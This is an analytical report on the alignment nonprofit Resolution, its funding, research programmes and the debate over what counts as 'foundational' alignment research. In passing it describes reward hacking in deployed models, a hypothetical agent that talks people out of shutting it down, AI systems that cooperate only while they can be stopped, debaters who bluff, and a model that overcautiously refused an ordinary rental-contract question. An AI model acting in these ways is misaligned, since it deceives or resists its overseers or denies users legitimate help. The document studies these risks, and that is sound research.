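Resolution is a nonprofit that employs alignment theorists who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Timaeus and MIRI. Its founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that no existing theory is likely to be enough by itself. They hope to do better by developing several theories together, with AI systems doing much of the work. This approach takes more money, computing power and security than a small nonprofit can usually provide.

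### The first six months

Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus launched Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. They renamed it two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. They aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million.

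The groups raised far more money as one organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The base grant alone is about 450 times what the learning-theoretic agenda, Dovetail and QACI had publicly raised in total in 2023 and 2024. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and was to be the only funder at first.

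Resolution pays far more than most theorists are used to. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Sixty researchers on $346,000, the second-lowest level, would cost about $21 million a year. That should leave a lot of the grant for computing, which Resolution wants for AI-assisted reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments.

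Each research area has a director, who sets its direction and culture, chooses its staff and reports to Irving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Irving named six areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Scalable oversight uses methods such as debate to supervise AI systems whose work people can't reliably check. Personas are clusters of traits that tend to change together. For example, when researchers in one experiment trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise dictators.

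By early September Resolution had an Agent Foundations team of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes that they will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's old team. MIRI had declined to sponsor this kind of work two years earlier, even with funding from others. The team is working on better foundations for game theory, the question of when one agent should trust another or accept its authority, and a theory of concepts that builds on Eisenstat's condensation.

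There is no exact figure for Resolution's size in December 2026. The seven founders, the Agent Foundations team and Murfet's two co-authors on *Patterning in Practice* add up to 14 people. The job site Simplify gives a range of 11 to 50 staff and listed five open roles in November, but parts of its company pages look machine-written. After six months, Resolution is therefore probably still short of its two-year target.

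Its output is harder to judge. Work that appears within months of a launch usually began somewhere else, so the publications don't yet show whether bringing the groups together was a good idea. *Patterning in Practice*, the September paper on biased reward models, is the most substantial result so far, but it extends a method that Murfet and Wang had already published. Irving's page, *Geoffrey Irving*, also lists an evaluation of lie detectors for AI models, posted soon after the launch, and a more recent piece called "Thousand-dimensional structure".

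### Why not rely on experiments at AI companies?

Irving describes the companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he objects that all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and that a method that works on those might fail on a system much cleverer than its supervisors. The founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system.

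Irving and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were already arguing at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about how models would behave as they grew. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well. Irving expected something to change when models passed the human level, and nobody could know beforehand whether the change would be for the better.

One of his examples is Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to avoid racist remarks, mostly in answers to factual questions. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write racist poems. His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had recently refused to answer a mundane question about his rental contract, as though it were a cyberattack.

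That reply is weak, because a model that is too cautious about rental contracts is not dangerous. Irving gives better evidence elsewhere in the interview. Companies have tried hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its developers' scoring, but the models they sell still do it. He also points out that a Go program trained only against a weak opponent learns bad moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. People who grade an AI system more capable than themselves are like the weak opponent.

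Irving sees at least three ways to study superintelligence before it exists. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced model they can train, which is mainly what companies do. They can run small experiments built to contain one particular obstacle, or they can write down a mathematical model. Resolution plans to concentrate on the second and third. One limit of experiments on today's models is that the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, so researchers can learn little from them about debates that last hundreds of turns. A mathematical model can already cover debates of that length.

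Experiments can also find such problems early, however. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the solutions. She found that a debater could make a false argument whose flaw neither side could locate, which is the obstacle that prover-estimator debate tries to overcome. She had fixed several other weaknesses in the rules before getting stuck on this one. The founders are right that good behaviour in current models gives little assurance about much stronger ones, but a well-designed experiment can do some of what they want from theory.

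### Why put several theories together?

The founders don't think any one of their approaches is very likely to succeed. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano similarly thinks that no current approach in the field has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

Working on several theories improves the odds that at least one works, but by less if they can all fail for the same reason. If five theories each have an independent 15% chance of working, there is a 56% chance that at least one works. If there is instead a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives too soon for any of them, and otherwise each has an independent 30% chance, each theory still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 42%. Irving's best guess is that superintelligence is two or three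 years away, so all of Resolution's projects could realistically fail together for lack of time.

Resolution's more interesting argument for combining theories is that a partial success in one area can fill a gap left by a partial success in another. In its best example, complexity theorists may be able to prove that two AI debaters have a safe equilibrium, in which both argue honestly and neither could do better by changing strategy. The proof wouldn't show that training will reach that equilibrium.

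A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an honest argument convinces the judge 60% of the time, while a bluff convinces the judge 90% of the time if the opponent misses its flaw and 10% if the opponent finds it.

| Chance that the opponent finds the flaw | Honest argument succeeds | Bluff succeeds | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 74% | Bluffing |
| 37.5% | 60% | 60% | Equal |
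| 50% | 60% | 50% | Honesty |

If debaters who seldom find flaws give up looking for them, a training run that starts at 20% will end with both sides bluffing, while one that starts at 50% will end with both sides honest. The safe equilibrium exists in both cases, but only the second run reaches it. Learning theory could help by showing where the boundary between these outcomes is and when training crosses it. Developers might then teach the debaters to find flaws before letting them compete.

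The founders say singular learning theory might supply the "knobs", meaning the points in training at which developers can best influence a model, but not the right settings for them, which scalable oversight might supply. Irving has also suggested an experiment in which researchers would train a small model many times, save perhaps 1,000 snapshots, and map where runs branch towards good or bad behaviour. They could then test which changes to the training method move a run from one branch to another.

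The founders think separate organisations would exchange ideas like these too slowly. If superintelligence is three years away, groups that compare notes every six months will do so only about six times before it arrives. This is a reasonable argument for close contact, and the UK AISI and Timaeus researchers say they joined forces partly because of their experience of working together. But nearly all the combinations Resolution describes are still plans, and people from different fields may share a building without finding each other's work useful.

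The practical reasons for a large organisation are stronger. AI companies now withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods, and may refuse to share them with outside researchers who have poor security. One organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects. It can also raise a very large sum more easily than many small ones can, and the founders expect most of their impact to come from heavy use of AI.

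The founders stayed outside the AI companies, although joining one would have solved the problems of access and security. This was partly because they thought most safety research inside companies had converged on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They also wrote that they "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles, which is easier for people who don't work for the companies.

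Some theorists chose other organisations. ARC and Simplex remained separate and were also expanding when Resolution launched. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded another theory nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). It seeks precise definitions of safety and mechanisms that provably meet them.

### Does theory help to screen automated research?

Resolution expects AI systems to produce far more research than people can check. The founders argue that theory makes this manageable, because a result has to be supported by a proof as well as an experiment. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an informal proof is worth hundreds. Irving adds that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work, because computers can check proofs, which lets developers train models to produce correct ones.

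Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ways to make a model safer and 10 of them would work. An experiment passes 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones, and a theoretical check is equally accurate.

| Screening | Good proposals left | Bad proposals left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Experiment | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Experiment and theory, unrelated errors | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
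| Experiment and theory, same errors | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A second filter helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but not if both make the same mistakes, as they can when they rely on the same bad definition. Suppose a theorem states that some agent never resists shutdown, where "resists" means physically blocking the button. The proof could be correct, and an experiment could confirm that the agent leaves the button alone, but the agent could still talk people out of pressing it. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match what people meant.

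Proof has become much less of a bottleneck. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which an AI system had refuted shortly before Resolution launched. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in alignment theory, language models have helped to settle two of the conjectures about natural latents. But the founders also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Alignment has few problems as well defined as Erdős's, so they expected to begin with something more like ordinary AI-assisted programming, in which people and models gradually build something large together.

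Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates experimental research, such as finding out which training method raises a given score, from conceptual research, which includes deciding what the score should measure. He thinks AI systems will soon do much of the experimental research. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no verifiable measure of progress. He argues that if people could automate it well, they would have more or less solved the whole problem, since the same systems could work out how to do the rest.

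By this distinction, proving a theorem about debate is theoretical work that AI systems can already take on, while most work in agent foundations is conceptual. Irving's argument that theory is easy to automate therefore applies well to some of Resolution's teams and poorly to others.

Conceptual research depends heavily on judgement about which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. At its launch, Resolution wrote that models certainly had less of this judgement than the best human researchers, who acquire it through long experience and close mentorship. The organisation plans to bring experts together, give them many chances to use their judgement, and collect data from which models might learn it.

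Irving thinks models are worse at tasks that need intuition or loose planning than at tasks a computer can score. He expects them to catch up fairly soon, and thinks the lag is not years long, because companies keep gathering data on a wider range of work. He complains that there is too little data on how good models are at the tasks that are harder to score, so his forecast is an informed guess.

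A model might overrate its own ideas, which would make it a poor judge of which ones to keep. Resolution plans to have models from different developers check each other, which should help if their biases differ.

Small errors of judgement also add up. If an argument that some system is safe relies on 50 separate judgements, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only 36%. "Automated alignment is harder than you think", a paper by Bowkis and colleagues that Irving also posted, discusses the danger of mistakes that nobody catches. Resolution's founders cite the paper and say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are trying to help. Their philosophy team plans to study which conceptual work, if any, people should delegate to models.

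Theory probably helps to screen automated research, but mainly once somebody has found the right definitions, which makes people who are good at finding them more valuable. A definition that would once have led to years of work on proofs can now lead to theorems within weeks, and researchers will notice a bad one sooner if its consequences are absurd. Irving thinks some better definitions may still be easy to find, because very few people have looked for them. MIRI's former researchers spent much of their careers looking, so they are a sensible choice for Resolution, though their record shows how slow the search can be.

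### Reservations inside and outside

Although his Agent Foundations team has joined Resolution, Gillen thinks the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He considers efforts to delay or stop the race towards it generally more important than technical research. A similar view led MIRI to part with the team, but Gillen thinks the theory is still worth doing in the meantime.

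He also writes that joining is not a "moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution. Before joining, he worried that its interest in automated research might help to make AI systems more capable and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will only try to make good use of existing systems. It may be hard to do that without also helping to make AI more capable because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, the abilities that let AI systems do alignment experiments are largely the same ones that let them improve AI. Cotton-Barratt therefore doesn't think speeding up that kind of automation is a priority. He is more favourable towards automating conceptual research, though he thinks it has dangers too.

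Irving agrees with Gillen about delay. Asked when companies should slow down, he said "now", and that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard the technical problem is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate between them at the ILIAD conference in August, in which Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, but in his 80,000 Hours interview he said the success he hopes for from the research is well short of highly probable.

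Smaller organisations may suffer if Resolution succeeds in hiring. Timaeus has already lost its research director and its executive director to Resolution, and UK AISI has lost its chief scientist, Irving. Irving says he left for family reasons. He thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should join governments, and that UK AISI finds senior researchers much harder to recruit than junior ones. Small theory groups can't match Resolution's pay. Its lowest advertised research salary is several times the £36,000 a year that Dovetail pays full-time fellows.

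The founders acknowledge that they may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers. They also said at the launch that they didn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and that this might harm their opportunities. This is a real drawback for a field whose newcomers have mostly had courses and short fellowships. A large employer that hires only experienced theorists depends on other organisations to train the next ones.

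Since then there have been some signs of change. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page for prospective trainees, mentions launching or revamping a grantmaking or fellows programme as a possible project. The Coefficient Giving grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other people's research. None of this is large enough yet to make up for the people Resolution has hired away.

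### Can theory change how companies train their models?

The founders admit that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models. That includes Timaeus, where several of them worked. Irving did help establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a now widely used method in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This is good evidence that alignment researchers can change standard practice, but much weaker evidence that outsiders can do so by proving theorems, because he did that work inside OpenAI and DeepMind.

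Resolution plans to identify an obstacle that will affect some method on very capable models, then show in a simple setting that one algorithm fails because of it and another does not. A company could try the second algorithm on its own models. Irving accepts that outsiders won't see everything in a company's training process, so the company would have to make the final adjustments. He also says that companies used to dismiss theory and now say they want to do it, but still do hardly any. Decades of success with experiments have given them little reason to change.

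Cost may be a larger problem than culture. Irving thinks the algorithms that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 10. A company in a close race will be reluctant to accept that. A temporary pause, or even a little pressure from governments, might make such an algorithm practical. So Resolution's chances of influencing frontier training depend partly on the kind of slowdown that MIRI gave up research to campaign for.

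Resolution's research could also give governments a better reason to slow AI companies down, if it proved that a method most of those companies rely on will fail beyond a certain level of ability. Resolution could publish such a proof without access to anyone's training run, but it would have to persuade people that its assumptions hold for real models.

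## Does "foundational" still name one kind of research?

"Foundational" now covers several research programmes. Foundational researchers generally want reasons to trust an AI system in situations nobody has tested, but they disagree about what to study, how to study it and what would count as success. Resolution employs people from several of the programmes, which can make the programmes look more alike than they are.

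### How people use the word and its relatives

In the narrow sense, "agent foundations" means MIRI's original agenda, which was about how an agent should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out, locate itself in the world, make decisions and trust its successors. People usually include the other problems in *Embedded Agency* too. The term can also mean any research into what agency is, and MacDermott and his co-authors used it even more broadly in their 2023 dialogue. Someone who says that MIRI gave up on agent foundations may therefore mean that it gave up one agenda or the whole subject.

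LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, which collects posts on the subject, mixes the two senses. Its list of basic confusions comes mostly from *Embedded Agency*, but the posts also cover natural latents, infra-Bayesianism and computational mechanics. People who count researchers also classify the work differently. Stephen McAleese put Vanessa Kosoy's group under agent foundations, while Arb Research gives her learning-theoretic agenda its own entry.

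The term "theory" is just as loose. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes it as "figuring out what we need to figure out, and then doing that". By this definition, research is theoretical if nobody has yet posed its problem clearly. In 2025 Arb Research instead described theory as developing "a principled scientific understanding" that helps people understand and control AI systems, including current ones. Singular learning theory (SLT) fits that description well, although the reviewers put it in another category.

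The reviewers have little confidence in their own headings. In 2024 they noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and wondered whether their categories were wrong or whether no tree of categories would work. In 2025 they listed one paper, a sketch of a safety argument based on debate, under three headings, only one of which is in the theory section.

Resolution says it aims at "higher confidence". Its founders want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in situations people control, such as training and tests, will carry over to situations they can't. This defines the work by its purpose, so both experiments and theorems about agents can count, but only if they supply such reasons.

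### Five tests

If foundational research is one kind of research, the people doing it should share at least some of the following: questions, assumptions about future AI, methods, a standard of success, and colleagues and institutions.

| Programme | Main question | AI it assumes | Methods | Success would be | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | What is an agent, and when should it trust another? | Capable agents of any design | Philosophy, proofs | Concepts precise enough for designing safe agents | Resolution, Dovetail |
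| Natural abstractions | Which concepts will different minds share? | Any capable mind | Proofs, some experiments | A reliable way to read an AI's concepts | Wentworth and Lorell; Eisenstat at Resolution |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | What can a limited agent learn, and what makes it aligned? | Agents that people build using the theory | Proofs | A proof that a training procedure gives an aligned agent | CORAL |
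| SLT | How do data and training shape what a network learns? | Neural networks | Proofs, many experiments | Predicting and controlling what a network learns | Timaeus, Resolution |
| Heuristic explanations | Why does a network behave as it does? | Neural networks | Conjectures, proofs, algorithms | Estimates at least as accurate as sampling | Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Which training procedures would make a model safe? | Models that training shapes well enough | Proofs, some experiments | A proof that unsafe behaviour becomes rare | Resolution, formerly UK AISI |

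No column has the same entry all the way down. Several of the cells are also debatable.

Only agent foundations and the learning-theoretic agenda directly study what an agent is. Natural abstractions is a borderline case. A theory of agents needs a theory of concepts, but the two "agents" in Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem only make predictions. They have no goals and never act, so the theorem would apply equally well to two weather models. ARC's methods for estimating a network's output don't involve agents.

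SLT, heuristic explanations and asymptotic guarantees all assume that people will build advanced AI roughly as they do now, by training neural networks, which is the defining assumption of prosaic alignment. Before 2024, people usually contrasted foundational work with prosaic work, but these three programmes are both. The 2024 reviewers replaced "prosaic" with "iterative" because the researchers it described wouldn't have chosen the word "prosaic", not because of this overlap.

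Theorists tend to be pessimistic, but that doesn't set theory apart from engineering. The reviewers label each agenda by how bad a situation it prepares for. In 2024 they labelled natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and ARC's work "worst-case", Timaeus and Alex Altair's group Dovetail "pessimistic", and iterative alignment "optimistic-case". AI control, which is engineering, is also labelled "worst-case".

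SLT is the hardest programme to classify. Like other machine-learning researchers, its researchers study existing networks, run many experiments and sometimes measure progress by benchmark scores. But Watanabe's theorem covers a very large class of models, and the experiments are mostly meant to show how learning works in general. SLT is therefore foundational if the word means seeking a general theory. Removing style bias from one reward model is closer to applying the theory, even though the same people do both kinds of work.

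UK AISI avoided this problem in its Alignment Project by sorting research by academic discipline. Its *Learning Theory* covers how training and a learner's built-in preferences affect what the learner does in new situations. Applicants don't have to decide whether their ideas are foundational.

Even the two programmes that study agents directly differ on what success would look like. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair wrote that he didn't see a path to a good future in which a single dominant AI works out people's values and maximises them. Kosoy hopes to build an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them. The two views may be compatible, since her AI need not dominate the world, but a theorem that is major progress for one researcher could matter little to the other.

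The programmes overlap most in their people and institutions. Sam Eisenstat works on both agents and concepts. David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism before he joined ARC. Martín Soto worked on decision theory and criticised natural abstractions, and by 2025 the reviewers listed him under asymptotic guarantees. But people also move between theory and practical work. Kaarel Hänni, now on Resolution's Agent Foundations team, appears in the 2024 review under interpretability. The overlap is good evidence that these researchers form a community, but that community could include several kinds of research.

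### Can theorists do without experiments?

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair describes a method that might seem to unite the field. He thinks agent foundations falls between mathematics and science. Unlike mathematicians, who can study any structure that interests them, he is trying to understand something in the real world. But he does this by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, rather than by observing the world as scientists do. He compares being asked which experiments he plans to run to being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype.

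One reason is that powerful agents don't exist yet, and creating one as an experiment would be far too dangerous. Altair also doesn't think current AI models display what he wants to understand. More fundamentally, he thinks researchers already have the information they need. Physicists see a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, whereas AI researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They want to know what follows from those laws, such as how many of the possible systems would seek power whatever their goals were.

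Altair takes the theory of computation as his model. A computer can be made of many different materials, so once people had the right definition of computation, they could prove things about it without checking them against any machine. They worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. He doesn't claim that thinking is always enough. Chemists needed experiments, because many different theories of matter would have fitted everyday experience.

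He also wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could settle every question in logic. Altair admitted that he wasn't confident of the history. The readers are right, but their correction only slightly weakens the analogy, because Turing still reached the right definition without an experiment. He was, however, working on a precise problem that other mathematicians had already posed, and agent foundations has few such problems.

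A reader who works outside AI safety made a longer criticism. The reader pointed out that people and language models both exist, and that both behave like agents in some ways and not in others. The reader argued that a theory of agency should explain which ways, and that this requires data. The reader also suspected that computation is an unusually neat subject, since most intuitive ideas never get such a clean definition. Mateusz Bagiński, who later organised AFFINE's seminar, made a milder version of this point. He thought the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, or more like the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some things but have to simulate the rest.

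Another commenter defended Altair by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and information theory. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested and corrected them and threw out the failures. Both are right about the history. Research can begin with pure thought, but these examples are reassuring only because the ideas were later tested.

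Altair answered that he doesn't object to contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't have been surprised to need a few more years. This is a reasonable defence of working without experiments at an early stage, but a researcher who works this way may spend years on the wrong definitions, relying only on their own and their colleagues' judgement to notice the mistake.

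Cole Wyeth, who also works on agent foundations, showed in the same discussion that some of its ideas can be tested sooner. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting data from the "universal distribution", the mixture of all programs that AIXI uses, and apparently they are. Wyeth called the connection to theory very loose, but his prediction was about existing systems and could have been wrong.

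Altair thinks his account applies to all of agent foundations, but says that other parts of AI safety can usefully run experiments because they ask different questions. So by his own account, his method doesn't extend to SLT. In a dialogue with Elizabeth about chaos theory, he considers defining a paradigm as a set of methods that people agree solve problems. Agent foundations might acquire a paradigm in that sense, but the six programmes together have nothing close to one.

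### The case for one category

The programmes do share a dissatisfaction with testing. Gillen points out that most engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen, and design for them. A bridge engineer, for instance, can calculate what will happen under a load the bridge has never carried. AI developers can't do anything similar, and Gillen wants theory that would let them.

In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy describes what might go wrong without it. Companies might call AI systems aligned when they behave well enough to sell, even if the systems go along with people's wishes only because people can still stop them. Companies would then hand over more and more of the economy to the systems, and every test would go well until the systems no longer needed to cooperate. Their behaviour could change suddenly even if their abilities improved smoothly.

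Each of the six programmes aims to give some reason to expect good behaviour to last, or a way to find out that it won't. ARC's estimates of rare behaviour are one example.

The *Shallow reviews* give some support to this view. They record which standard alignment problems each agenda might help with, including the problem that an AI's goal may match the intended one only in training. The reviewers list this problem for agent foundations, the learning-theoretic agenda, heuristic explanations and asymptotic guarantees in 2025, and for Timaeus in 2024. Natural abstractions is the only one of the six without it. However, they also list it for some practical work, such as training language models to explain their own workings.

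Some ideas also appear in more than one programme. For example, both logical induction and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm use betting markets. Resolution notes that ARC's research has produced conjectures that people from other areas of complexity theory might be able to settle. The Agent Foundations team counts infra-Bayesianism as part of the tradition it wants to continue, along with logical induction and corrigibility.

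### The case against

If the programmes were parts of one science, bad news for one should usually be bad news for the others. Mostly it wouldn't be.

| Suppose that | Who would suffer | Who would barely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capable minds form very different concepts | Natural abstractions, condensation | ARC, SLT, debate |
| Some networks do things for no reason anyone could find | ARC, natural abstractions | Learning-theoretic agenda, debate |
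| Real networks are nowhere near the limit in Watanabe's theorem | SLT | Everyone else |
| Few important truths have robust arguments | Debate | Everyone else |

Most of the links between these programmes are weak. ARC's work could succeed without shared concepts because its explanations don't have to make sense to people. Kosoy wants people to build AI on principles they understand, so her programme could still work if networks turned out to be impossible to explain. The second row does link two programmes, since a network that nobody can explain might also have no concepts that anyone can read.

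The six programmes may be parts of one undiscovered theory, though Wyeth doubts this even for agent foundations. His *We are confused about agency* (2026) compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, but they work through many different mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all. He argues that researchers in fields from economics to computer science already have good theories of parts of agency, and that most established agendas each focus on one confusion that matters for safety. He names Kosoy and Appel as exceptions because they tackle the whole subject more or less directly.

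One commenter replied that the dominant theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, has enough flaws to suggest that a much better one remains to be found, as Einstein's theory once did when physicists held older ideas of space and time. Wyeth answered that the dominant theory works well for ideal agents, and that he saw no reason to expect an equally elegant one for agents with limited time and memory. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as those limits are removed. As Wyeth said, this describes what a good theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists.

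A third objection, harder to dismiss, was that a unifying theory might still be found. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about how genes regulate one another, and might have thought the main ideas were already in place. Alignment researchers can't easily tell whether they are in the same position. The possibility of a unifying theory is a good reason for some people to look for one, but it doesn't make today's programmes one kind of research.

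### A family with a blurred edge

No single feature is common to all the research called "foundational", although each kind resembles some of the others. Natural abstractions research resembles agent foundations in its history, and it resembles ARC's work in its hope of understanding what is inside a network. ARC's work resembles that of the debate theorists in its use of complexity theory, and it resembles SLT in its subject.

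A shared motive isn't enough to define foundational research, because plenty of engineers at AI companies would also like to trust their systems outside the lab. A second condition is that foundational researchers look for results that hold across a broad class of systems, including ones nobody has built. This includes SLT and excludes most safety testing. It leaves some of the more ambitious interpretability research on the border, which seems right. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* proposes a wider heading, "Foundations of Intelligent Systems", which covers such interpretability research as well as natural abstractions and MIRI's work. That heading has the advantage of not assuming that future AI will be an agent.

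Foundational research divides most clearly into theories of minds and theories of training. Agent foundations, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda aim at truths about agents or concepts that don't depend on how today's developers build AI. SLT, heuristic explanations and asymptotic guarantees are about neural networks and the procedures that train them. Naming the group is usually more informative than calling the work "foundational".

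Kosoy instead distinguishes two plans for how the world should develop AI. Under the plan she calls conservative, people stop other AI capabilities work as far as they can, develop a theory of agents until they can propose alignment methods with high confidence, and then test them cautiously. Under the incrementalist plan, developers make a more capable system, find a way to align it, check the result and repeat. Her own agenda clearly belongs to the conservative plan, while SLT or ARC's work could serve either. Two people could therefore prove the same theorem but disagree about whether anyone should be training large models, and some of Resolution's researchers probably do disagree about that.

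### What depends on the answer

**Funders** may pay for something other than what they intended. Resolution describes its grant from Coefficient Giving as money for "rigorous alignment research", which includes experiments and covers all its teams. Someone who thinks agent foundations is neglected can't assume the grant has fixed that, because the agent foundations team is only one of several. Funders also need different standards for different kinds of research. A year without a measurable result would be a bad sign for SLT but is normal in Altair's kind of work. If funders apply one standard to both, they will probably favour SLT whether or not it is more valuable.

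Most of these programmes could fail without harming the rest, so funders should also judge each one separately, whether or not they agree with MIRI's verdict on agent foundations.

Newcomers learn very little about a job from the word "foundational". Altair never runs PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, while someone working on SLT will probably use such software constantly. A student who loves proofs and dislikes programming could be happy at CORAL but miserable at Timaeus. Several people have switched later, but each programme takes months to learn. Newcomers would do well to choose a question before asking which field it belongs to.

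Anyone measuring the size of the field has to say which programmes the total includes and use the same list every year. Counting posts under a label doesn't avoid the problem. LessWrong's page on agent foundations, for example, includes a post about customer service chatbots as well as Kosoy's papers.
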